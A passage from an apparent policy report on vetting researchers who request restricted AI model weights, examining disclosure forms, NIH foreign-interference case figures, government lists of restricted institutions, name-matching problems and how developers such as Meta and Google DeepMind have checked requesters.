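Questions are more effective with people who are not determined to deceive. Some will declare a tie they would never have volunteered. Others will withdraw, particularly if their contract requires secrecy and keeping the secret would mean signing a statement they know is false. A committee could copy NIH's approach to consulting and ask whether any employer or funder has told the requester to conceal the relationship.

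Every extra question also produces wrong answers from honest people. Bell writes that researchers submit inaccurate or incomplete documents "most often without malign intent", although she gives no figures. If she is right, most of the false answers a committee discovers will be mistakes, and the committee should let requesters correct them before drawing conclusions. Narrow questions would reduce these mistakes, since "Does a military or state security body employ you or pay for this work?" is easier to answer correctly than a request for every foreign connection. Even then, one of the PLA's civilian cadres could sincerely but wrongly answer "no".

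### People and ties outside the rules

The American forms cover some past ties but not others. NIH requires researchers to list outside professional appointments only if they were active in the last three years. For jobs at a researcher's main place of work, the University of Hawaii's medical school, JABSOM (2026), tells applicants to list academic and institutional appointments from their whole career. Researchers also list their degrees. A former lecturer at a missile university should therefore list the job, while someone who held an outside consulting post there four years ago need not. The talent-program certification covers only the day of signing, so a researcher who left a malign program last week can sign it truthfully.

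Visiting scholars usually give the host university as their affiliation during the visit and may not mention the employer they will return to. Digital Science, a research data company, found that stays of two years or less were common among researchers with ties to both American and restricted institutions. A committee could ask where the requester worked before the current post and whether that employer is holding a job open.

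Graduate students usually do not fill in the forms, because funders do not normally treat them as senior or key personnel. Hu Xiaoxiang in Agder and the NUDT student in Trondheim were both doctoral students. If they had been in the United States, even on federally funded projects, they would probably never have filled in a common form. Yet a student may be the person in a laboratory who downloads the weights and runs the model. The AlphaFold 3 form has no field for the names of colleagues who will share the weights.

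The forms also don't cover people who do not apply for federal money, including many company scientists and foundation-funded researchers. Most scientists outside the United States have never completed one. The American questions would not work well for them, because the questions are about foreign ties and these requesters' main employers are already foreign. A chemist at a civilian university in Chengdu could truthfully report a job in a country of concern, and the committee would learn only what it already knew from her address. The committee needs to ask her about military and state security bodies, including those of her own country.

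### Canada's narrower question

Canada requires a disclosure closer to what a committee needs. Its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern has applied to federal research grants since May 2024. Applicants first state whether their project aims to advance a technology on a government list, which includes artificial intelligence and several life-science fields. If it does, each researcher with a named role must attest that they are not currently affiliated with, or receiving funding or in-kind support from, any organisation on a second public list. That list names organisations connected to foreign military or state security bodies.

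The attestation takes minutes, and an honest person can check the answer by reading the list. Researchers do not have to decide whether a foreign contract is malign, and most international work is unaffected. But the attestation omits most of what the American forms collect. It does not cover past affiliations or ties to organisations that the government has failed to list, so a scientist whose institute uses an unlisted cover name could still sign.

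American funders are also moving towards list-based bans. In July 2026 NSF announced that it would bar the researchers it funds from collaborating with organisations on US restricted-party lists, with a planned start in fiscal 2027 (Hsiao 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). The ban also covers those organisations' employees and replaces case-by-case approval, according to Quaggin (2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*).

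The details were still in draft in late November. In *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), FASEB welcomed a revised version that names the lists and continues to protect conferences and open scientific exchange. On 4 December, McKenzie (2026) reported further calls for NSF to revise its research security policies in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*.

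## What did the NIH foreign-influence investigations find, and how?

Since 2016, NIH has investigated grantees who may have left foreign jobs, grants or companies off their forms. It regularly publishes counts of its findings, which give an access committee some idea of how often such suspicions are confirmed. NIH established serious violations in 86% of the cases it raised with universities, but it raised fewer than four in ten of the allegations it received, so the 86% is easy to misread as the rate for all allegations.

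### From an allegation to an outcome

According to NIH's *Process for Handling Allegations Related to Foreign Interference*, a case can start when a university reports one of its own staff, an NIH employee notices a discrepancy, or a tip comes from an anonymous source or law enforcement. Staff at NIH's Office of Extramural Research, which oversees grants to outside institutions, then check whether NIH money is involved, whether they have enough verifiable information to proceed, and what the scientist has already disclosed. They search papers, press releases and other public material for foreign posts and grants. Lauer told Mervis (2020), a reporter for *Science*, that vetting one allegation could take several months.

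If the concern remains, NIH writes to the university, usually to its vice-president for research. In the letter, NIH restates the disclosure rules and asks for the scientist's contracts with foreign institutions. It also asks for the applications, award notices and progress reports for any undeclared grants, in the original language and in English. NIH requests a reply within 30 to 60 days.

NIH checks the reply mainly for overlap, such as a foreign grant that paid for the same experiments or a foreign job that covered the same working hours. It can then restrict the funds, seek repayment, refer the case to the health department's inspector general or ask the university to name a different lead scientist. The university decides whether to dismiss anyone. Lauer calls these compliance reviews and says they "are not government investigations", so NIH relies on the university to find the documents.

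In one of his anonymised cases, a scientist held full-time contracts with both an American medical school and a foreign university. He had received five foreign grants in seven years and credited them in several published papers, but mentioned none of them to NIH. When NIH wrote to the school, the school replied that he denied receiving any foreign funds. NIH pressed further, and the school found grant applications that named him as the lead scientist. He then said he had lent his name to help a former student and had never read the application. The school concluded that he had played a major part in writing it and had supervised the work abroad. It took action against him and refunded part of his salary to NIH.

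The scientist's papers gave NIH a reason to write to his university, but only the university could establish what he had done. Universities often didn't know about foreign ties until NIH contacted them. In slides for an NIH advisory council, *Foreign Interference and Research Integrity*, Lauer (2020) quotes a university telling a scientist that it had not known about his extra funding until NIH got in touch. Other scientists told their universities that the foreign affiliations listed in their papers were errors. A committee that searched a requester's publications would probably hear the same explanation, and sometimes it would be true.

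### 721 allegations and 273 cases

The latest figures, which run to 12 June 2026, are in *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026). NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists since 2017 and had contacted institutions in 273 cases. It had established at least one serious violation, meaning an undisclosed grant, talent award, patent, company stake or other financial conflict, in 236 of those cases and found no violation in 10. The remaining 27 are presumably still open or involve an undisclosed affiliation that NIH doesn't class as serious.

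In 122 cases the scientist resigned or lost their job, and universities excluded another 57 people from NIH grants but continued to employ them. The government recovered money or agreed on repayments in 55 cases, totaling $39.6 million. The Justice Department took action in six of those 55 cases.

Courts convicted three of the scientists, none of them for espionage. Charles Lieber of Harvard was convicted of false statements and tax offences, and Song-Guo Zheng of Ohio State University went to prison for lying on grant applications. The third was Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University, whose lawyer, Peter Zeidenberg, said the conviction was for unpaid taxes and had nothing to do with undisclosed affiliations (Report on Research Compliance, *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger*, 2024).

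NIH wrote far more of these letters in the early years, first contacting the institution in 2018 or 2019 in 158 of the 273 cases. According to Valdez (2025), in *NIH Testimony on Research Security and Foreign Interference*, universities reported their own staff in just over 10% of cases in that period and do so in more than half now. She attributes the change to better awareness of the rules.

NIH has kept receiving allegations, but few now lead to a letter. An earlier *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Lauer and Valdez, 2024) reported 651 allegations and 258 cases as of the end of May 2024. Over the next two years, NIH added 70 allegations but only 15 cases. It may still be vetting the newer allegations, or they may be weaker than the earlier ones.

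Findings can also change while a review is open. In December 2025, Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2025) reported 237 serious violations and 8 cases with none. Six months later, NIH had two more cases in total but one fewer serious violation, so it must have withdrawn or reclassified at least one finding.

### Why 86% is not the accuracy of a suspicion

The 86% applies only to cases that had passed NIH's own vetting. In the other 448 cases, NIH never contacted the institution, and it did not report how many of those people were innocent. NIH might have dropped an allegation because the scientist had disclosed the tie, which would clear the scientist. But it might also have dropped one because the scientist had no NIH grant, or because the tip, though possibly true, was too vague to verify.

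*Research Security* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), analyzes 657 NIH allegations made up to 2024. In one chart, the label "no violation" covers the people whose institutions NIH did not contact. A note under the chart explains this, but a reader who missed it could easily think NIH had investigated those people and found nothing.

Because of the missing information, the share of the 721 cases in which the original allegation led to a serious violation could be anywhere from 33% to 95%. The low figure (236 cases) assumes that none of the 448 had broken a rule, and the high figure assumes that all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 2026 report gives no way to narrow the range.

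In June 2020, Lauer (2020) reported in *ACD Working Group on Foreign Influences on Research Integrity Update* that NIH's first screen of 399 scientists was positive for 251, negative for 76 and undecided for 72. About three-quarters of the decided cases were positive, but a positive screen meant only that the case deserved further scrutiny. Mervis describes the 76 as exonerated but doesn't give NIH's grounds for dropping them.

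There is also some dispute about what a confirmed violation proves. Zeidenberg, who has represented scores of accused researchers, told Report on Research Compliance that in virtually all the cases of undisclosed grants, the grant appeared elsewhere in the application, for example in a biography listing papers that credited the foreign funder. He thinks the scientists did not understand that they had to declare grants that did not pass through their American university, and that NIH did not read their applications carefully.

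He is an advocate for the accused, and his account does not fit the people in Lauer's examples who denied having foreign contracts they had signed, but it may well fit many of the others. NIH's rule requires scientists to declare ties in a specified place, while an access committee wants to know whether a requester is concealing a sponsor. A scientist who names a foreign funder in a journal article may have broken NIH's rule but has still disclosed the funder publicly. NIH does not publish how many of the 236 meant to deceive it.

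NIH seems to have been right about most of the facts. By June 2020, 71% of the 87 institutions it had contacted in writing had acknowledged noncompliance. Lauer told Mervis that institutions had persuaded NIH it was wrong in fewer than 10 cases. These admissions are weaker evidence than an independent review would be, because universities depend on NIH for money. People GAO interviewed said universities may put their relationship with a funder ahead of defending an employee. A scientist usually has to rely on the university to appeal.

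### Which ties leave a public trace

NIH divides its cases by where the concern began. Its own staff opened 135 after noticing discrepancies between grant documents and published material, universities reported 85, and the FBI referred 53. In the 2026 report, the percentages for each source's findings use all 273 cases as the denominator. Undisclosed talent awards therefore appear as 18.3% for NIH's own checks and 17.9% for the FBI, which makes the two sources look alike. Dividing by each source's own cases gives a very different result:

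| Finding | NIH's own checks (135 cases) | University reports (85) | FBI referrals (53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed affiliation | 112 (83%) | 75 (88%) | 51 (96%) |
| Undisclosed grant | 98 (73%) | 58 (68%) | 41 (77%) |
| Undisclosed talent award | 50 (37%) | 41 (48%) | 49 (92%) |
| Any serious violation | 110 (81%) | 75 (88%) | 51 (96%) |

Lauer and Valdez (2024) calculated the rates this way in their November edition and got almost the same figures for talent awards, 38.5% and 92.3%.

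The three sources differ a great deal on talent awards but hardly at all on undisclosed grants. One likely reason is that scientists credit their funders in published papers, where anyone can notice a foreign grant, while talent contracts are private. The FBI may have had access to information that NIH staff could not find in publications. If so, a committee that relied on publications would be better at finding foreign grants than private contracts, and a requester's arrangement with a military institute could easily be a private contract.

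Even in NIH's own cases, its staff probably could not have found all 50 talent awards from public documents alone. The table records what NIH knew after the university had replied, so NIH may have learned of some awards only when the university handed over a contract.

But the comparison does not measure how good the FBI is at detecting talent awards. Its agents may have referred these scientists because they already suspected them of joining a talent program, which would explain a high rate. NIH's staff started with papers, so they naturally found people with grants. Someone would have to run a publication check on the same 53 people to learn how many of the FBI's 49 talent awards it would have missed, and NIH has not published such a test.

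The table also leaves out referrals that NIH did not pursue. According to Lauer, as of June 2020 the FBI had named 121 of the 399 scientists under suspicion, but only 60 of the 189 whose institutions NIH had contacted. About half of the FBI's names had not yet led to a letter. NIH's labels have also changed. Lauer counted 75 referrals from law enforcement among 214 cases in 2021, while the 2026 report lists 53 from the FBI among 273. NIH may have moved some cases to another category, but it gives no explanation.

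In GAO's analysis of all 657 allegations, those from universities generally ended in a violation, while those from the FBI and NIH's own staff had more mixed results. This partly reflects which allegations NIH chose to pursue, because GAO counted institutions that NIH never contacted as having no violation. University reports were still plausibly more accurate, because a university that reports its own professor may already have read the contract.

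### What the investigations did not test

NIH's *About Foreign Interference* lists three problems the agency looks for: undisclosed foreign support, financial conflicts of interest that nobody identified or managed, and breaches of confidentiality in peer review, such as sending other scientists' grant applications to China. "We focus on grant noncompliance," Lauer told Mervis. NIH refers suspected espionage or theft of intellectual property to the inspector general or the Justice Department.

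A committee therefore can't use the count of 236 serious violations to work out how many scientists had a military or intelligence sponsor, because an undeclared grant from a civilian science foundation counts the same as one from a weapons laboratory. One of Lauer's slides from September 2020 lists "Military" under the heading "New Concerns", but the 2026 tables have no row for it.

NIH also did not need to check whether a scientist's stated employer was genuine. The people it investigated worked at American universities, hospitals and research institutes that it already funded, and the hidden tie was to someone else. None of its recorded cases involved an equivalent of the Xi'an paper institute, so they are not evidence that the same methods would expose one.

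NIH also did not check every scientist it funds. GAO found that NIH reviews a scientist when somebody suspects or reports a problem, while the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation compare research proposals with public and commercial data to verify disclosures. NIH told Congress that fewer than 1% of the roughly 40,000 lead scientists it funds had been linked to concerns about foreign interference. The share with undisclosed ties could be higher, because NIH did not investigate a random sample of the rest.

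### What NIH had that a committee would lack

NIH already had applications, progress reports and publication lists from the scientists it investigated, often going back years, and could check them for contradictions. The 189 scientists in the June 2020 count had a median age of 56, and three-quarters held active NIH grants, according to Lauer. Scientists with long careers have usually published many papers, any of which might mention a foreign post. A doctoral student who requests model weights may have published only two, and the committee may never have heard of her.

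NIH could also get help from the scientist's employer. American universities searched their files and handed over contracts because they wanted to keep their grants. A university abroad has little reason to do this for an AI company, and privacy or employment law might prevent it.

The FBI supplied about a fifth of the cases, including many of those involving talent awards. A private access committee could not count on such help. NIH also had more time. It still had 26 reviews open in June 2026, long after an access committee would have had to decide.

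A committee could most easily copy NIH's practice of searching publications for second affiliations and foreign funders. NIH's own staff opened half of the 273 cases, and a committee could read a requester's recent papers in an afternoon.

NIH has published a decision matrix, a table showing which ties will lead it to contact an institution and when it will require safeguards. NIH (2026) says the matrix is meant to help researchers understand how it might respond to their disclosures. According to Valdez, only current membership in a malign talent program automatically disqualifies a scientist; other ties may lead to questions or conditions. A committee could publish similar rules for requesters, but it would have fewer conditions to impose. NIH can fund a scientist while a university manages the scientist's conflict of interest, whereas a committee with lasting doubts about a requester would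 have to refuse the weights or offer hosted access instead.

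## What can lists of restricted universities and institutes catch?

NIH staff had to read papers and contracts to find a foreign tie. An access committee can much more quickly look up a requester's employer on a published list of institutions that a government distrusts. A match may settle whether the developer needs an export licence, but it is weaker evidence about the requester personally. A lookup will also miss anyone who hides a listed employer.

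### What an Entity List entry requires

The US Commerce Department first published the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury now need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), a majority vote can add an organisation but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep an old entry in place.

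By September 2025 the list covered more than 3,400 organisations and people, according to Kharon, a company that sells screening data. Several are universities. Commerce added NUDT, the PLA's science and technology university, in 2015 for using American processors in supercomputers that officials believed were supporting nuclear explosive activities. It added the Harbin Institute of Technology, a civilian university, in 2020 for acquiring and trying to acquire American goods for PLA programs. Commerce listed both for their conduct, but it listed HPSTAR, the high-pressure physics centre, for its connection to China's nuclear weapons academy.

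Anyone who sends a listed organisation an item subject to US export regulations needs a licence if the organisation's entry covers that item. Some entries cover all such items and others only certain kinds. The Commerce Department most often reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

But an entry does not forbid all contact. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) confirms that American companies may deal with listed organisations, though the Bureau regards every such transaction as a "red flag" that calls for caution. Companies may buy from a listed university or do research with one, and the research results need no licence if the partners are free to publish them.

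Export regulations may cover sending model weights even when they don't cover writing a paper together. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the data a company puts into a joint project may fall under the regulations even if the results do not. A developer would first have to establish whether the regulations cover its weights. If they do, it might need a licence to send them to a requester at Harbin, even if she was honest.

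### How the other lists differ

The Pentagon keeps a separate list, aimed at universities and institutes, under Section 1286 of the 2019 defence act. The Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses) published its *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* in July 2026. Since the start of fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves collaborating with a listed institution or using its equipment. The rule also covers the institution's employees. A joint paper can therefore be lawful under the Entity List but ineligible for Pentagon money.

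The attestation that Canadian grant applicants sign is based on Canada's list of Named Research Organizations. Public Safety Canada drew up the list with experts from across the federal government, according to the Government of Canada. Academica's *Canada releases list of foreign organizations banned from federally-funded research partnerships* reported that it covers organisations in China, Iran and Russia. The University of Waterloo's *Policy on Sensitive Technology Research & Affiliations of Concern (STRAC)* counts 103 organisations on the list, but the machine-readable copy in OpenSanctions' *Named Research Organizations* has 156 entities, perhaps because it counts some affiliated bodies separately.

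The Australian think tank ASPI publishes a tracker that grades Chinese institutions by risk but has no legal force. Its researchers relied mainly on Chinese-language pages from universities and government agencies, according to *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019). They looked for defence laboratories, officially designated defence research areas, clearances for classified work, and agreements with SASTIND, the agency that runs China's defence industry.

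| List | Who compiles it | Test | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Five US departments, led by Commerce | Reasonable cause to believe that an organisation acts, or may act, against US security or foreign policy | More than 3,400 entries in September 2025 |
| Section 1286 list | The Pentagon | Activities that threaten US national security | 130 institutions in July 2026 |
| Named Research Organizations | Public Safety Canada | Military, defence or state security connections that could endanger Canada | 103 organisations |
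| China Defence Universities Tracker | ASPI | Defence and security links in public sources | 159 institutions in 2019, since expanded |

The compilers use such different tests that they often disagree about the same university. Joske reported in 2019 that Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Peking University jointly ran a laboratory for very small devices that the PLA had established in 1996. The Pentagon added Shanghai Jiao Tong in July 2026 but still has not listed Peking University. Tsinghua University's agreement with SASTIND put it within the scope of ASPI's research, but the Pentagon lists only one Tsinghua body, a centre for security and strategy.

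Both compilers may be right by their own standards. ASPI tries to assess the risk that a relationship could serve military ends. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research, defended the 2026 list by saying that every institution on it "has demonstrated problematic behavior", according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*. A university could have deep defence links without doing anything the Pentagon could document.

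An access committee needs to decide which of these questions it is asking before it chooses a list. If it wants to keep a model away from foreign armies, ASPI's evidence is more relevant, since it records what kind of defence work each university does. The Pentagon's list gives no reasons for its entries, so a committee could not tell from it why Moscow's Higher School of Economics and a Russian institute of marine biology appear alongside the PLA's missile university.

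### The ownership gap

A listed company can set up a new company and order goods through it. Under the Commerce Department's traditional test, an entry covers the listed organisation's branches, which are legally part of it, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. The law forbids a subsidiary to act as a front for its listed parent, but the exporter still has to find out that it is doing so.

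Commerce tried to close this gap in September 2025. Under its Affiliates Rule, any foreign entity at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed organisations would automatically face the same restrictions. Their shares are added together, so a company would be covered if two listed companies each held 25 percent of it. Exporters who could not work out the percentage would have to resolve the doubt, find an exception or apply for a licence. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (Koren and Spicher, 2026), estimates that the rule added controls on about 20,000 companies in China alone.

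The rule was in force for only about six weeks. Commerce suspended it for a year after a trade truce between Presidents Trump and Xi, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, an access committee has no duty under this rule to trace a requester's owners, though it would be sensible to ask a small biotechnology company who owns it.

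The rule would help much less with universities and public institutes, because nobody holds shares in them. In 2006, for example, a state-owned defence electronics conglomerate became one of the agencies supervising the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC), in Chengdu, and agreed to support its management, laboratories and staff exchanges. Joske counts nine universities that defence conglomerates supervise in this way, and 61 that SASTIND has agreed to "jointly construct" with the ministries or provinces in charge of them. An ownership search on any of these would lead to some part of the Chinese state, but so would a search on a public teacher-training college with no defence work.

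A committee would have to ask who supervises such institutions, who pays for their laboratories and who appoints their leaders. The HPSTAR entry was based on this kind of test, since it covered bodies "directly affiliated with" the weapons academy as well as those the academy owned.

An ownership test can also catch too much. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a law firm's analysis, a hospital that met the test would face the restrictions whether or not it had any military function. Hospitals owned by a military organisation that Commerce had not named would not face them through that ownership.

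COGR, AAU and APLU (2025), which represent American universities, told Commerce that the rule would be hard to follow because many foreign partners would be unable or unwilling to supply ownership details, and no central database would record what Commerce had already decided. They predicted that universities would turn down reputable partners because they could not verify the owners. The associations were lobbying for a lighter rule, but the prediction is plausible because exporters would be liable even for mistakes made in good faith. An access committee with no compliance staff would be under more pressure to refuse.

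### Why names are hard to match

A text search of the Section 1286 list for "Xi'an Jiaotong University" finds nothing because the Pentagon misspelled the name as "Xi'an Jiatong". The list also misspells Hangzhou Dianzi University as "Hangzhao Dianzi University". Searching for the Chinese names in the next column would find both universities, but that column also has errors. The entry for the Air Force Command College has the Chinese words for "institution code" instead of the college's name.

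Translation causes further trouble. HPSTAR is listed with the alias "Beijing High Voltage Research Center", presumably because the same Chinese word can mean high pressure or high voltage. The Pentagon lists eight variants of the name of a defence laboratory at Xidian University that works on antennas, and six of them omit the word "defense". A list of aliases helps only when its compiler has heard of the alias. The Pentagon's list includes the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, the PLA's most widely used cover name, but not the Xi'an institute that Joske exposed in the same study as existing only on paper.

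Other aliases are so general that they would flag innocent people. "Institute of Physics" appears under the Chinese Academy of Sciences but is also the name of the professional body for physicists in London. "Institute of International Relations" could refer to any of several institutes around the world. The Pentagon gives "Xi'an University of Technology" as another name for Xi'an Technological University, but a separate university in the same city uses that name. A scientist at that separate university could match the list without any connection to the one the Pentagon meant.

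A search that accepts near matches catches misspelled names but returns more false matches for general ones. The Commerce Department tells exporters to treat a near match as a red flag and compare other details, such as the address, the officers and the line of business. It also tells them to assume that two addresses are the same if they cannot rule it out. This works reasonably well for shipments, which have to go to a street address. The AlphaFold 3 form asks for a country and a website, so a committee using a similar form would have to write back to the requester for a street address.

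Personal names are even less reliable to match. The Entity List includes individuals, and Chinese names lose their characters and tones when written in Roman letters, so several different names can all become "Yang Jian". The New Zealand politician who had taught at a PLA institute has that name, and so do many other people. A match on a personal name alone is close to worthless. It becomes useful when the institution, field and dates also fit, but then the committee is relying on those details rather than on the name.

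### A listing describes an institution

Commerce applies a listed university's licence requirement to the university's employees, even those who also work for an American company. The requirement does not cover students, because they do not owe the university the kind of duty an employee does, but enrolment is still a red flag. Former employees are not covered either, but they call for extra care. Separate rules based on citizenship may apply to anyone in these groups.

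These distinctions follow legal status, and danger may not follow it. Hu Xiaoxiang, whom Norway expelled over missile research, was a doctoral student.

A university's own figures on spending and graduate jobs give some idea of how many of its people work on defence. The Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry, spent 52 percent of its research budget on defence in 2018, according to Joske. Just under 30 percent of the group's employed graduates join the defence research sector each year. The share is higher among people with doctorates, who are the most likely to request a model's weights, and reaches up to half at some of the seven. At UESTC the figure for graduates in 2017 was 16.4 percent.

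A committee has good reason to ask more questions of someone from Harbin, but refusing everyone there would turn away many people who will never do military work. The problem would be worse at the broad civilian universities that the Pentagon has listed more recently. Kharon reported that the July 2026 update added Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong universities. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong have large medical schools, whose researchers are obvious users of a restricted biological model. A cancer researcher at Fudan would match the same entry as an engineer there with a military contract.

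The Department of War makes some allowance for this when it reviews grant proposals. Under its 2026 decision matrix, joint papers and patents are useful background but cannot by themselves justify refusing to fund fundamental research. Reviewers also consult more lists than before. The previous year's matrix referred to only four, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*.

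### How many scientists match a list

Digital Science, the research data company, published the broadest count in October 2026. Xueying Han, its head of research analytics, compared the affiliations printed in more than 3 million papers with restricted-entity lists from the United States and allied governments. The papers dated from 2016 to 2025, acknowledged US federal funding, and represented about 1.9 million researchers who gave a US affiliation.

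Digital Science found that 2 percent of the researchers held both a US affiliation and a restricted one in the same year. Of those with ties to both, 48.2 percent had held the US affiliation for 24 months or less, or 14,549 people over the ten years. That puts the whole group at about 30,200, or 1.6 percent of the 1.9 million researchers, which roughly fits the 2 percent.

The study measured open ties, because these scientists' affiliations appeared in print. The 2 percent therefore cannot serve as the base rate of hidden sponsorship, meaning the share of all requesters who have a hidden sponsor. It could be far too high, since most of these scientists may have concealed nothing and have no military sponsor. It also leaves out everyone who kept a second employer out of their papers. The figure does suggest how much work list matching would create. If a committee's requesters resembled this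 group, about one in fifty would match a list in a given year.

Han also found that the share of federally funded papers with a restricted affiliation fell by 30 percent from 2018 to 2025. Scientists may have ended these ties, or some may have stopped listing their second affiliation as the rules became stricter. A method that relies on the affiliations listed in papers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

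To catch the ties that visiting scholars' forms miss, Han proposes that institutions screen all researchers consistently, match the checks to the sensitivity of the research, and impose a cooling-off period where the risk warrants it. Digital Science sells research-security screening that uses the same database, so it would gain if universities adopted consistent screening. However, its figures are not especially alarming, and Han argues against broader limits on international work.

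### The Pentagon audits

In August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 American universities to review their ties to institutions on the Section 1286 list and to organisations associated with renamed Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centres. The universities had about two weeks, until 31 August, to report what they had found and done, and their eligibility for future federal research money depended on it. DefenseScoop noted that the department did not explain why it had chosen those 30.

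In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 audited universities had dealt fully with the foreign ties it had identified. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reported more than 80 "termination-related actions", some of which were precautionary and involved organisations that are not on the list.

The precautionary terminations are hard to interpret. The universities may have found partners that the Pentagon should have listed, or they may have cut off anyone who could look bad because they would rather end a harmless project than lose federal money. The Pentagon published no details that would show which explanation is right, and no finding that the research had reached a foreign army. Academics quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) said the "steady erosion" of research ties was hurting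 both countries.

The audits worked quickly because the Pentagon could withhold something from the American partner. It has no such leverage over Fudan or Harbin. An access committee also lacks leverage when a listed university sends it a request directly, and there is no American institution involved that it could order to investigate.

### How lists age

From 2018 to 2024, Commerce added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average. By 26 June 2026 it had added none for eight months, the longest gap since 2008, according to Koren and Spicher. The pause and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule both followed the same trade truce. Koren and Spicher argue that a list that stops growing covers fewer of the relevant organisations over time, because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries. Commerce listed one firm, Tenco Technology, in 2019 for trying to obtain electronics for Iranian weapons.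 The firm then changed its name at least twice, and Commerce had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024.

So a new institute may be missing from the Entity List more because of trade diplomacy than because of anything officials know about it. Old entries persist because removing one requires a unanimous vote.

The Pentagon updates its list more regularly, but critics in Congress still think it is far behind. On 14 October 2026, less than three months after the July edition, John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, asked the Pentagon to make many additions. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026) lists 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 62 laboratories and 58 universities, along with 22 talent programs. Adding the 134 institutions would more than double the Pentagon's list, which now has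 130.

They would also change what a listing means, because Moolenaar's grounds do not require evidence that a university misused American research. His grounds include formal agreements with SASTIND and oversight by defence bodies, which are close to ASPI's indicators. He also wants the Pentagon to bar anyone funded by the China Scholarship Council, a Chinese government body that pays for study abroad, from Pentagon-funded research. That rule would catch some military scientists, but also students whose only connection to the state is a scholarship.

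Much of the evidence for such additions is years old. Joske reported in 2019 that Shandong University hosted three defence laboratories, but the Pentagon did not list the university until 2026. A biologist there who applied for a model's weights in June 2026 would have passed a check against the Section 1286 list but failed it in August, with no change in her work or employer.

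## Have AI developers been able to tell who their users are?

A list check assumes that the committee knows who is applying and where they work. AI developers have often known less than that about their users. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. It could do this because customers used the models through online accounts. The few developers that have sent weights to approved researchers had fewer people to check, but they could not switch the models off afterwards.

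### LLaMA and AlphaFold 3

Meta announced its LLaMA family of language models on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described this as a public release, but researchers had to apply for the weights. Meta decided case by case, and an applicant's affiliation mattered a great deal. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta offered the models to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations who accepted a noncommercial licence.

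On 3 March someone posted a file-sharing link to the models on the forum 4chan. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that AI researcher Matthew Di Ferrante had compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and found that they matched. Two US senators later wrote to ask Meta what it had done to prevent abuse of the model. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley reproduces their letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*.

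Futurism's *Loose Lips* inferred that the leaker was most likely someone Meta had given early access. That is plausible, but a thief could also have copied the files from an approved researcher's computer. A researcher who leaked them could have filled out the application truthfully. Even if a university had confirmed the person's job, Meta would still have lost control of the model within a week. The match that Di Ferrante found suggests that the LLaMA files, unlike those of AlphaFold 3, did not carry a separate identifier for each requester.

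The AlphaFold 3 form is a current example, with a single field for a non-commercial employer. Google DeepMind requires the information to be accurate and up to date. Boston University explains that the download link goes to the work email address on the form. Someone who invented an address at a real university would therefore never receive the link. But a visiting student may have a working university address, and a front institution can issue its own addresses.

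The terms of use go a little further than the form. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes a condition that researchers at non-commercial organisations must not be acting on behalf of a commercial one. A chemist secretly paid by a drug company to run the model would break this condition, but one working secretly for a defence ministry would not, so the terms have the same gap as the form. Google could close it by adding military and state security sponsors to the condition, although a dishonest requester could still accept the terms.

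Universities also differ in how many of their users Google learns about. The University of Hong Kong reads Google DeepMind's terms as requiring every user there to request and download a personal copy, so Google receives the name of each student who runs the model, if everyone complies. Where colleagues share a copy instead, as the form allows, one approval can cover people Google has never checked.

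If Google is unsure about an applicant, it can refer them to a Google DeepMind website where people can use AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial work without receiving the weights. The website handles a more limited range of ligands, the molecules that bind to proteins. That would hinder some projects, but many innocent researchers would probably prefer it to a refusal.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Customers used both through hosted access.

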